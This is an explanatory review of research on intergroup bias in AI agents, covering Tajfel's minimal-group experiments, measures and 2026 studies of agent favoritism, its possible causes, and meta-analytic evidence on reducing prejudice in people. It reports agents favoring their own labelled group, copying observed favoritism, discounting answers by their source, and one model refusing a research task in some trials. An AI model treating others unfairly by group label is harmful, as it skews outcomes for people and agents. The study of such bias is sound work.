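# Reducing intergroup bias among AI agents: which interventions work, and how strong the evidence is

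## What is intergroup bias, and how is it measured in AI agents?

Intergroup bias is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than members of other groups when the task gives no reason to. Social psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century, and one of their main findings is that randomly sorting strangers into two named groups is usually enough to produce it. Researchers have now run the same kind of experiment on AI agents, and many agents show a similar pattern. People who build systems from such agents therefore have a practical reason to learn what reduces the bias.

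An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps. Software describes the situation to the model, carries out the action the model writes, reports the result and prompts it for the next action. In research on intergroup bias, the actions mostly involve other agents, such as dividing points between two of them, voting for one or offering one an alliance.

A society is one independent run of an experiment in which several agents share a history. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) builds most societies from eight agents, split into two groups, who play ten rounds of a point-sharing game. After each round, the software adds lines to the agents' logs, such as "A7 (Blue team) gave you (Gold team) 4 of 10". Because the agents in a society react to one another, Chen counts each society as a single observation.

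The words "Blue team" in that line are a group label, the visible text from which an agent can tell who belongs to which group. Agents that exchange only text have no faces or accents to go by, so they rely mostly on the label. The label can be a single sentence. For example, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tell a model "You have been assigned to Group Blue" without indicating what Blue stands for.

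Outside the laboratory, groups can form among AI agents without anyone intending it. Developers increasingly combine models from several companies, and Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, point out that an agent's identity or role can then reach its peers through system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), agent names or message headers. The label may be a model family (one developer's line of models, such as Qwen or Gemma), a vendor, a team such as billing or legal, or a role such as planner or reviewer. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, imagines a customer service network whose agents route valuable queries to the agents they trust. If that trust depends on labels, the labels will affect which agents receive those queries.

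### Bias, stereotype and good reason

An agent's in-group is the group its prompt assigns it to, and any other group is an out-group. Three other things look like intergroup bias but need different remedies.

The most familiar kind of bias in AI models is stereotyping of human groups. A model may associate a religion or a gender with some trait because that association appears in its training text. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this demographic bias from intergroup bias, which needs only a boundary between "us" and "them". A developer could remove every stereotype from a model and still find that it favors Group Blue over Group Green, because nobody holds stereotypes about Group Green in the first place.

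Language models that grade texts also tend to rate their own higher, and one suspected cause is that they recognize their own style. Intergroup bias differs from this self-preference because it favors a whole category of agents, including ones the model has never met. The two are easy to confuse when the category is a model family, since members of one family may write alike. Del Giudice and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the family names, so that each agent and its peers appeared under a false one. The agents mostly grouped by the announced name, which style recognition cannot explain.

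Sometimes the task justifies treating groups differently. If only one team's agents can read Japanese, it makes sense to send them the Japanese contracts. Experimenters rule this out by making the labels meaningless. Chen reshuffles them for every society, so that "Gold" predicts nothing about an agent. In a working system, a model family's name may carry real information about ability, and an agent that relies on it is not obviously wrong. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest replacing the name with a description of the relevant capability, which would keep the useful information and remove the group label.

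Bias is harder to identify when an agent has a history with a group. Suppose an agent has received little from Gold members for ten rounds and then gives little to a Gold stranger. The label now carries some evidence about how Gold members behave, although the stranger has done nothing. Chen counts the resulting difference in giving between groups as favoritism but reports it separately from the difference that the label produces alone. This separation matters when choosing a remedy because hiding a label and changing a history require different interventions.

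### Tajfel's experiments

The standard method for measuring intergroup bias comes from the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, who described it in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, November 1970). To test whether discrimination needs a conflict of interest or a history of hostility, Tajfel designed groups that had neither.

Psychologists call a group minimal when an arbitrary label creates it and its members share no history or interests. The first subjects in Henri Tajfel's experiments on such groups were 64 boys aged fourteen and fifteen from a single school, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. They estimated numbers of dots. In a later experiment, other boys chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) reports that the experimenters then told each boy privately which group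 he was in, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. The boys believed that their answers had decided this, but the assignment was random, and no boy knew who else was in his group.

Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give any to himself. The booklet showed the options as a matrix with two rows, one for each recipient, and he picked one column. Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, reproduces a matrix that runs from 18 points for the in-group boy and 5 for the out-group boy to 5 for the in-group boy and 18 for the other. More than 70% of the boys made choices that favored their own group, and the average choice lay between 14 points versus 9 and 13 versus 10, with the larger share going to the in-group boy. The bias was moderate, and many choices also showed some concern for fairness.

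A second matrix shows what the boys were after. It has thirteen columns, of which the two ends and the middle are enough to see the conflict:

| Column | In-group member gets | Out-group member gets | In-group lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 7 | 1 | +6 |
| Middle | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Far right | 19 | 25 | −6 |

A boy who wanted the most for his own group, or the most for everyone, would choose the far right. A boy who wanted his group to be ahead would choose the far left, even though the person he favored would get 12 fewer points there. Brown reports that the boys' average choice fell between 13 points for each side and 12 for their own side with 11 for the other. They gave up six or seven points for their own group to avoid falling behind. Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Claude Flament concluded in 1971 that trying to maximize the difference between the groups had the clearest effect on how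 the boys divided the rewards.

One choice cannot separate all these motives, so experimenters show the same matrix again with the two rows swapped. The far-right column then gives the in-group 25 and the out-group 19, and every motive except fairness favors it. *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Blank, 2003) describes a subject who picks 21 for the in-group and 17 for the out-group in this version, but 10 and 7 in the version where getting ahead conflicts with in-group profit. Counting columns from the left, starting at zero, these choices are at positions 10 and 3. The difference, 7 out of a possible 12, is the "pull" of wanting to be ahead.

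In Blank's own experiment with 32 people, fairness was the dominant strategy for about half of them, and maximizing the in-group's lead was dominant for seven. A small average bias can thus come from a few strongly biased individuals among many fair ones, and this also applies to averages over agents.

Critics objected that the subjects did what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, answered that few subjects guessed the hypothesis, and that those few did not always conform to it. Tajfel added that even if a hint from the experimenter were enough to produce the effect, someone would still have to explain why competition between groups is so much easier to trigger than cooperation. The first answer is stronger because it rests on what subjects reported after the sessions. The basic finding has also lasted. Sánchez-Zavala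 and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found in-group favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though to varying degrees. A similar objection applies to language models, which could be reciting a famous experiment from their training text.

### Four measures for agents

Some researchers give agents Tajfel's task almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues, for example, had 64 agents choose columns from matrices with two rows and thirteen columns. Most recent work relies on one of four other measures: who gets resources, who gets friendly treatment, who sides with whom, or whose answers an agent adopts. Because these measures capture different things, a method that lowers one won't necessarily lower the others.

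**Points.** Chen's agents divide ten points between an in-group candidate and an out-group candidate, and favoritism is the difference:

Fav = points to the in-group candidate − points to the out-group candidate

The scale runs from −10 to +10, and zero means equal treatment. Chen uses two versions of the task. In the costless task, as in Tajfel's design, the agent can keep nothing; the prompt reads, "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." In the stake task, the agent can also keep points for itself, so it loses every point it gives.

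In an invented example, a Blue agent divides ten points between A2, also Blue, and A5, who is Gold. In the costless task, it gives A2 nine points and A5 one, so Fav = 9 − 1 = 8. In the stake task, where it can also keep points, it keeps four, gives A2 four and gives A5 two, so Fav = 4 − 2 = 2.

Fav fell from 8 to 2 because the agent gave away six points instead of ten and divided them more evenly, with A2's share falling from 90% to 67%. Had the share stayed at 90%, Fav would have been 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8. Keeping points therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 6-point drop, and the more even division accounts for the other 2.8. Anyone comparing the two tasks should look at the in-group's share as well as the difference.

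A single score does not show what caused it, since an agent might simply prefer the candidate whose name comes first. Chen therefore compares decisions that differ in one respect:

Label effect = Fav (labels shown, no history) − Fav (labels hidden, no history)

History effect = Fav (labels shown, with history) − Fav (labels shown, no history)

The label effect, which Chen calls the "cue effect", is the favoritism that a label produces on its own. The history effect is what a record of past interaction adds to that favoritism. If the Blue agent in the stake task gives A2 and A5 three points each when it cannot see labels, Fav without labels is 0 and the label effect is 2 − 0 = 2. If after ten rounds of play it keeps one point, gives A2 eight and gives A5 one, Fav is 7 and the history effect is 7 − 2 = 5. The stake version is the better guide for most practical uses, because an agent that helps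 another usually uses up something of its own, such as time or budget.

**Actions.** Lee's societies contain twenty agents that meet in random pairs for 500 turns. At each turn one agent chooses among six actions toward the other, and each action changes a trust score by a fixed amount: +0.20 for cooperating, +0.15 for a compliment, +0.10 for offering an alliance, 0 for a neutral act, −0.05 for gossip and −0.15 for criticism. The measure, which Lee calls action homophily, compares the average change toward the two groups:

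H = E[Δt | same group] − E[Δt | different group]

Here Δt is the change in trust that one action causes, and E stands for the average. Suppose an agent cooperates with in-group members six times in ten and compliments them the other four times, for an average of 0.18. Toward the out-group it does the reverse, for an average of 0.17. H is then 0.01, even though every action was friendly. Counting how often each action occurs would not reveal this bias, which lies in who receives which action. Lee also reports the accumulated gap in trust, but H reflects the model's own behavior more closely, because the accumulated gap depends heavily on the simulation's rules, which feed trust scores back to the agents and compound small differences.

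**Communities.** Del Giudice and colleagues measure whether a population splits into camps. In their games, each agent casts a vote every round and sends it, with a short message, to two peers of its choice. The researchers draw a graph in which the link from agent i to agent j reflects how often j's next vote matched the vote i had sent. They then use a standard algorithm, the Louvain method, to find communities, which are sets of agents with stronger links to each other than to the rest. Finally, they compare these communities with the labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is near 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they coincide.

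A second statistic checks that agreement really is higher within groups:

Edge density ratio = average link strength within groups ÷ average link strength between groups

A value of 1 means no preference. The researchers use the term "factionalism" only when both statistics pass their tests. The method needs only a log of who told what to whom and what each agent decided next, not a special task, so a company could apply it to a system already in use. However, it measures separation and not harm. Two camps can form without either treating the other worse, so an AMI score is best read alongside a measure of outcomes, such as how often the whole group succeeds.

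**Conformity.** Soffer and colleagues ask whose word an agent takes. A model first answers a question alone. It then sees seven peers who all give the same wrong answer, and conformity (C) is the share of trials in which it abandons its own judgment for theirs. The researchers vary only the group of the seven:

In-group shift = C (in-group majority) − C (no groups mentioned)

Out-group shift = C (out-group majority) − C (no groups mentioned)

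The design follows a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which people conformed 32% of the time without groups, 58% with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group majority. A negative out-group shift is still bias, even though the majority is wrong in this design and resisting it gives better answers. The agent has discounted the answer because of its source rather than checking it more carefully, and it might discount a correct out-group majority in the same way.

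### Where one can intervene

A developer can try to reduce the bias by changing the agent's prompt, training or environment. The prompt contains the agent's instructions, and a developer can add a request to treat all groups alike or to reason step by step before deciding. Training changes the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, such as even-handed decisions.

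An agent's environment is what it sees, what it remembers and what it is rewarded for. Del Giudice and colleagues propose changing what agents see by having a coordinating program withhold the model names from them. Chen changed memory by replacing the agents' real logs with scripted ones, and changed rewards by letting agents keep points. Labels and logs also reach a model as text in its prompt, but changing them differs in purpose from adding an instruction. An instruction specifies how the agent should act, while a change to the environment alters the facts it acts on.

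The interventions also differ in who can use them. Anyone who deploys an agent can edit its instructions, but fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a developer that offers the service. Whoever runs the platform where the agents interact can change that environment, even when the agents belong to several companies and nobody can retrain them all.

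## How much do AI agents favor their own group, and why?

AI agents' favoritism toward their own group ranges from none to as much as the scale allows, depending on the model, whether the agent loses anything by giving, and what it has seen others do. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 experiments. Lee ran six small open models through long simulations, and all six treated their own group slightly better once they could see group labels. Chen tested eighteen commercial models, including OpenAI's flagship at the time, and separated the effect of the label from that of shared history.

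### Lee's 500-turn simulation

Lee labeled ten of the 20 agents in each society Kappa and the other ten Tilon, both invented words. Each agent had a short personality description, such as "diplomatic and fair", a running summary of its past interactions, and a trust score for each of the other 19 agents, which started at 0.5. The software showed an agent its trust scores before each choice among the six actions. Agents did not choose their partners, so they could treat the out-group differently but could not avoid it.

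The six models have 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), which is small by 2026 standards. Lee ran each one 20 times in each of these conditions:

- **Hidden:** agents never see their partner's label.
- **Visible:** labels appear in the lines that introduce the pairing and beside every name in the list of trust scores, up to 21 times per turn.
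- **Scarcity:** labels are visible, but an agent can cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in ten of its own turns. The software turns any further attempt into a neutral act.
- **Header only:** labels appear only in the introductory lines, so an agent sees two per turn.
- **Competition:** labels are visible, and the prompt adds that groups compete and that sticking together could pay off.

The table gives action homophily (H), which is zero when agents treat both groups alike and positive when they favor their own.

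| Model | Hidden | Visible | Scarcity | Header only | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.001 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.002 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.003 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

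All six models showed a bias, but only when group labels were visible. In one Qwen3 society, a Kappa agent met a Tilon agent and then a fellow Kappa on consecutive turns, with a trust score of 0.50 toward both. It greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the fellow Kappa. Across all of Qwen3's runs, in-group members received compliments 14.6 percentage points more often than out-group members, and cooperation 15.8 points more often. Multiplying each gap by the trust that the action adds, then adding the results, gives H = 0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20 ≈ 0.054.

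The bias made agents less kind to the out-group but not more hostile, since visible labels did not make any model criticize or gossip more. In Falcon's societies, visible labels lowered trust toward the out-group without raising trust toward the in-group. Average trust ended at 0.624 toward the out-group and 0.670 toward the in-group, compared with 0.671 overall when labels were hidden.

Two group labels per turn were enough to produce a bias in every model. In societies where the labels appeared only in message headers, the trust gap was between 34% (Llama) and 80% (Mistral) as large as with full labeling. A developer who removes most mentions of a group but leaves one in each message header can therefore expect much of the bias to remain.

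Scarcity did not increase favoritism. H fell by about half or more in four models and barely changed in Falcon and Gemma. This is a weak test of the long-standing theory in social psychology that competition over resources increases hostility between groups. Each agent had its own budget, so the groups were not competing, and the limit blocked the most valuable friendly acts, which left less room for favoritism.

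### How small differences add up

When one agent compliments another, their trust in each other rises by 0.15, while a neutral act leaves it unchanged. A slight preference for complimenting the in-group therefore widens the gap in trust a little on every turn. In Lee's runs, the gap was still growing at turn 500, when it ranged from 0.014 in OLMo to 0.100 in Qwen3.

To measure the rate of growth, Lee ran a simplified simulation without language models, in which agents either complimented each other or stayed neutral. Complimenting the in-group 10 percentage points more often produced a trust gap of 0.119 after 500 turns, or about 0.012 per percentage point.

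That rate looks about three times too high. The 500 turns are spread over 380 ordered pairs of agents, or about 1.3 turns per pair. Since a compliment changes trust in both directions, each agent's trust in another has about 2.6 chances to rise. One percentage point more compliments should therefore add 2.6 × 0.15 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004 to the trust gap. The real runs fit this estimate better, since Llama complimented its in-group 11.9 points more often and ended with a gap of 0.033, or 0.003 per point. Lee's own check makes the higher rate seem closer to the results only because it pairs that gap with a 5.3-point difference from the scarcity runs. The gap still accumulates at the lower rate, and each agent acted only about 25 times per run, far less often than an agent in a working system might.

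Counting how often agents take each action misses almost all of this bias. When Llama could see the labels, no action's share of its total changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. To detect the bias, an audit has to record who received each action.

Lee also reports effect sizes (d, the difference in standard deviations) of 0.84 to 4.52 for the trust gap. These come from matched pairs of runs, which removes much of the random variation and makes d larger, so they are not comparable with the d values in most studies of people.

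A population of AI agents can behave differently from what its members' individual biases would suggest. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction among models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn existing preferences, and that the outcome does not change in a simple way as the group grows. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues simulated learning agents with arbitrary labels and varied the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it. Some settings split the population by label, while others produced two hostile camps unrelated to the labels.

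### What changes when giving has a cost

Agents in Lee's study can take most actions, such as giving a compliment, without giving anything up. Chen asked what happens when an agent gives up something of its own, and how much of its favoritism then comes from the label.

After ten rounds of the point-sharing game, an agent in Chen's experiment has a log of about thirty events. It then makes a series of test decisions, each in a separate call to the model. This prevents one answer from influencing the next and lets the software show or withhold the log and the labels independently. The main comparison covers fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, with eight societies for each model and task. The project used about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million calls in total.

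The table gives the label and history effects in points out of ten. Agents can keep points in the stake task but not in the costless one.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, stake | History effect, costless | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
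| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Terra shows the pattern most clearly. When Terra can't keep points, it gives nearly all ten to its own group on the basis of a label alone, so history can add almost nothing. When Terra can keep points, the label effect falls to 2.25 and the history effect rises to 7.75. These add up to 10, so after ten rounds Terra gives every point to the in-group candidate and keeps none.

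Among the twelve OpenAI models with a substantial label effect when they could not keep points, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and was roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them.

A history raises agents' favoritism scores partly by making them more generous. In the stake task, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while most models with one kept fewer than 3. Giving away more points raises the favoritism score even when the in-group's share of those points stays the same.

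Chen calls the large label effect an artifact of a task in which the agent loses nothing by favoring its own group. This is a fair criticism of earlier studies, since it means they overstated the bias in decisions where the agent has something to lose. But an agent choosing between two equally able reviewers loses nothing either way, and the earlier figures may be the better guide to real decisions like that.

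The history effect also applied to agents with no history of their own. GPT-4.1 mini favored an unknown in-group member over an unknown out-group member by 3.5 points more when it had a log than when it did not. The effect grew with the number of rounds, and in GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna it was close to its maximum after two.

Smaller models gave less stable results. Rewriting the task in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10. Only nine of the fifteen OpenAI models kept a history effect above 2 points under all four wordings that Chen tried, so the claim that history dominates is well supported only for those nine. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect was also smaller in larger groups, falling from 5.95 with two agents per group to 3.49 with nine, perhaps because larger groups are harder to keep track of.

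### Does the bias grow with capability?

Earlier work suggested that group bias grows with model capacity. Chen cites a study by Yan Leng and Yuan Yuan that found this with arbitrary groups. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a different task. Models assigned work to members of artificial groups that did not differ, and came to give different groups different jobs. This sorting was stronger in newer and larger models.

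The OpenAI models follow this trend through the GPT-5 generation. GPT-4.1 nano shows almost no bias because it divides points roughly evenly whatever it has seen. The mid-sized models show a moderate bias, and several GPT-5 models reach the top of the bias scale. But GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also split evenly by default, whereas the smaller Haiku 4.5 did not. Chen did not test the most capable Claude model.

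A model that splits evenly between groups when it interacts with copies of itself may still be unfair among other agents. When Chen replaced the models' histories with a script in which each group favored its own, Astra favored its group by 5.6 points and Sonnet by 5.7, but Opus by only 0.8. Astra may therefore not stay neutral when developers mix it with agents that already favor their own group.

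### Patterns learned from human text

Lee proposes that models learned the bias from people. Stories, news and arguments often show insiders helping each other and outsiders posing a threat, and a model trained to continue such text may act the same way.

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" and found that they favored the in-group much as people do. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*, further training on partisan text made models about five times more hostile toward out-groups in general. The bias changed when the researchers changed the training text, which is stronger evidence that the text contributes to the bias than a resemblance between models and people would be.

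The reasons Lee's agents gave for their actions also fit. When labels were visible, agents named a group in 7% to 31% of their explanations, depending on the model. One Qwen3 agent justified staying neutral with "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction". The prompt had not said the groups were rivals, so the model must have added that itself. A model's stated reason is not always the real cause of its choice, but this one at least shows that the model associated the labels with rivalry.

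*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced the preference for "us" over "them" to a small set of connections inside four older models. Altering those connections reduced the bias but substantially damaged the models' general language ability. This would be expected if a model learns the bias and its language ability from the same text, and it suggests that removing the bias from a finished model could also damage its language ability.

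Human text cannot fully explain this bias, however. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that learned only from images and rewards. They came to prefer one color group over another because they had more rewarding experience with it. The artificial groups in the study by Wu and colleagues also had no reputation in any training text. Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did learn from human writing, yet a group label alone has almost no effect on them. Something in their later training may have removed the effect, but the published data do not show what it was.

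### Obedience to an implied instruction

Agents may favor their own group because the task seems to call for it, not because they prefer that group. A prompt that mentions two groups can look like a request to take them into account, since there would be little other reason to mention them. Tajfel's critics explained the favoritism of his human subjects in the same way.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time. With the original wording, agents gave all ten points to one candidate in more than half of their decisions. Deleting the clause "you receive nothing either way" cut that share to 25%. The deletion did not change what the agent could earn, so it must have changed how the agent understood the task. Adding an option to keep points reduced the share to zero. Calling the groups "teams" raised the costless label effect to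 its maximum in two models.

Familiarity with the experiment also matters. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave Tajfel's task to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and told it which experiment it was in. The in-group led by 21% to 25% of the points with the Klee and Kandinsky groups, and by 13% to 15% with nonsense groups assigned by coin flip. Memorization of the famous version may explain the difference, but some favoritism remained without the familiar details. When it had no assigned personality, the model also refused to divide the points in 10% to 24% of these trials, which the averages leave out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that newer models can more often identify the expected result of such an experiment, which makes them worse subjects.

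Lee tested this explanation by stating the competition explicitly in the prompt. If agents were following a hint, this should have strengthened the bias, but it weakened it in four of the six models. Lee concludes that obedience is not the main cause. That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the models did react to the instruction, though not in the way the test assumed. Llama, Mistral and Gemma complimented nearly everyone, in 98% to 99% of turns, which left almost no room for favoritism. Qwen3 began to gossip more to out-group members than to its own group.

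Chen's scripted histories provide a better objection. Agents that had seen their own group favor the other group went on to do the same. If they had been acting out Tajfel's result, they would have favored their own group.

### Conformity to observed behavior

Chen attributes the bias to agents copying what they have seen their group do. On this account, an agent whose log shows Blue members favoring Blue will also favor Blue, and will use the label to decide which strangers to favor. This accounts for much that the other two explanations do not explain. It predicts that the bias will grow with the number of rounds, extend to strangers and reverse when the observed behavior reverses, and all three happened.

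It also explains why Astra can be fair in one society and biased in another. Astra opens every game with an even split, so when it sees only even splits from others, it keeps splitting evenly. In a society where agents start with a slight preference for their own group, every agent sees more favoritism to copy each round.

Conformity cannot explain bias in the first round, when there is nothing to copy. The label effect appears without any history, and so does the result of Soffer and colleagues, whose models discounted a wrong answer merely because it came from the other color. Something else must start the bias, and the obvious candidates are human text and implied instructions. The current evidence does not show how much each contributes.

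The distinction between conformity and obedience isn't sharp either. An agent receives its history as text in a prompt, so it may take a log in which everyone favors their own side as a rule of the game. The two explanations predict different behavior mainly when the log conflicts with an explicit instruction.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about which interventions will work:

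| Intervention | If models learned the bias from human text | If the prompt implies it | If agents copy what they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide group labels | Works | Works | Works for strangers, but agents may still recognize individuals |
| Ask agents to treat groups alike | Helps somewhat | Works well | Helps little once the log is full of favoritism |
| Show a record of even-handed behavior | Helps little | Helps if agents take it as a hint | Works well |
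| Fine-tune on even-handed decisions | Works | Works if the model learns to ignore such hints | Works until the agent joins a biased society |

All three explanations predict that hiding labels will help, so a success there would do little to identify the cause. The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. If showing agents a fair record reduces the bias but asking them to be fair does not, conformity is the better explanation, and developers should focus on what agents see rather than on the instructions in the prompt.

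The right intervention may also depend on how long the agents have been interacting. When agents first meet, only the group label can produce a bias, and a clearer prompt or better training might be enough to correct it. After a few rounds, most of the favoritism comes from the record of earlier rounds, at least in the stronger models. Terra and Luna came close to their maximum favoritism after two rounds, so by the time a developer sees a bias in the results, the agents may already have learned it from one another.

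## How strong is the evidence that prejudice can be reduced in people?

Researchers can reduce prejudice in people, but usually only a little, and few experiments have checked whether the change lasts or affects behavior. Many proposals for making AI agents fairer borrow a method from psychology, and the main argument for trying it is often its record in people.

In 2009, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and Donald Green reviewed the research on reducing prejudice and found many theories but few studies that convincingly showed any of them to work. In *Prejudice Reduction* (2020), Paluck, Porat and colleagues found 418 randomized experiments from 2007 to 2019.

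The average effect in these experiments was 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). When American survey respondents rate their warmth toward Black people from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of their ratings is about 21 points, so an effect of this size would move someone from 40 to about 48. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay people rose from 31 to 61 between 1984 and 2016 (d = 1.09).

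So the average experiment reports a third of a change that took the country three decades. Yet 76% of the experiments tested what Paluck and colleagues call a "light touch" intervention, which is cheap and takes less than ten minutes. In one, people watched a three-minute film clip and imagined how a character felt. Either such exercises are remarkably powerful or the average is too high, and the sizes of the studies suggest the second:

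| People in the treatment group | Studies | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 74 | 0.61 |
| 26–34 | 74 | 0.42 |
| 35–48 | 75 | 0.37 |
| 49–77 | 70 | 0.34 |
| 78 or more | 73 | 0.19 |

In the largest studies, the person who started at 40 ends at 44.

### How publication bias inflates an average

Journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely if the intervention did nothing. So studies that find little effect often stay unpublished. This publication bias distorts the published evidence from small studies most.

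Suppose an intervention has a true effect of 0.2 and journals publish only significant results in its favor. With n people in each of two groups, a study's estimate has a standard error of about √(2/n), and it must exceed about 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. The results for 100 small studies and 100 large ones would be roughly these:

| | 25 people per group | 400 people per group |
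|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Smallest significant effect | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Studies published, out of 100 | 10 | 81 |
| Average published effect | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The published small studies overstate the effect more than threefold, because a small study with an accurate estimate could not have been statistically significant. Even if the intervention did nothing, two or three of the 100 small studies would be significant by chance, and their average estimated effect would be about 0.66. Researchers can also cause this distortion by measuring several outcomes and reporting only the ones that worked.

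Paluck and colleagues fitted a line relating effect size to standard error. The line predicted an effect close to zero for a study large enough to have almost no standard error, and they conclude that much larger versions of the same experiments would have shown no reduction in prejudice. That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on extending the line beyond most of the data, and the 73 largest studies still average an effect of 0.19. But that average may be inflated too. A study with 78 people per group must find an effect of about 0.31 to reach significance, and it would need about 430 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19.

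Small studies could also report larger effects even if journals published everything, because researchers who expect a large effect may recruit fewer people, as Linden, Pollet and Hönekopp (2024) point out in *Publication bias in psychology*. They examined 150 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) from three areas of psychology. The typical correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.16, the same as in 57 sets of replications that publication bias could not have affected. For the main results of individual papers, the correlation was much stronger, at −0.55, and Linden and colleagues could not tell how much of that was due to bias.

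This explanation does not fit the prejudice experiments well. Among light-touch interventions alone, the average effect was also smaller in the largest studies (0.16) than across all studies (0.35), and researchers probably could not have known in advance which ten-minute exercise would work best. Replications give more direct evidence. In one well-known study, people imagined a pleasant meeting with a member of another group, and the reported effect was 0.86. When many laboratories repeated the study, the average effect was 0.10.

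Effects have shrunk similarly in other areas of psychology. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* cites a project that repeated 28 studies, in which the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* reports that effects in large replications by several laboratories are about a third as large as those in meta-analyses of the same question. A third of 0.36 is 0.12, so a reasonable guess for a typical prejudice intervention is an immediate effect of 0.1 to 0.2, or two to four points on the warmth scale.

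### Can the data rank the methods?

Paluck and colleagues also report averages for each kind of intervention. "Large" in this table means at least 78 people in the treatment group.

| Method | All studies | Average d | Large studies | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined or second-hand contact | 137 | 0.37 | 18 | 0.12 |
| Exercises in thinking or managing emotions | 107 | 0.35 | 25 | 0.22 |
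| Redrawing group boundaries | 59 | 0.37 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Peer influence and discussion | 40 | 0.27 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Appeals to people's own values | 35 | 0.41 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Anti-bias and moral education | 20 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Stories, films and music | 12 | 0.43 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Diversity training | 6 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.07 |

Most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance, so it doesn't reliably rank the interventions. The figure for redrawing group boundaries has a standard error of 0.15, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.6. The estimate for stories and films is more precise, with a standard error of 0.07, but most of those studies measured only what people said about their attitudes.

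Face-to-face contact had an average effect of 0.28 across 28 experiments. Lowe (2025), in *Has intergroup contact delivered?*, calls the evidence for real-world interventions of any kind remarkably weak. All these averages would be easier to trust if more studies were preregistered. Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes selective reporting harder. Only 8% of the 418 prejudice experiments had preregistration, open data or both.

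### From survey answers to behavior

Only 7% of the outcomes in the 418 experiments were behavioral, while about two-thirds were survey answers about attitudes or beliefs. Such answers are easy to influence without changing anything else. For example, people who have just imagined a friendly chat with a Muslim stranger can guess why they are then asked about Muslims, and may adjust their answers. In the 34 experiments that measured both stated attitudes and automatic associations (usually by timing people's responses), the effects on the two were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.02).

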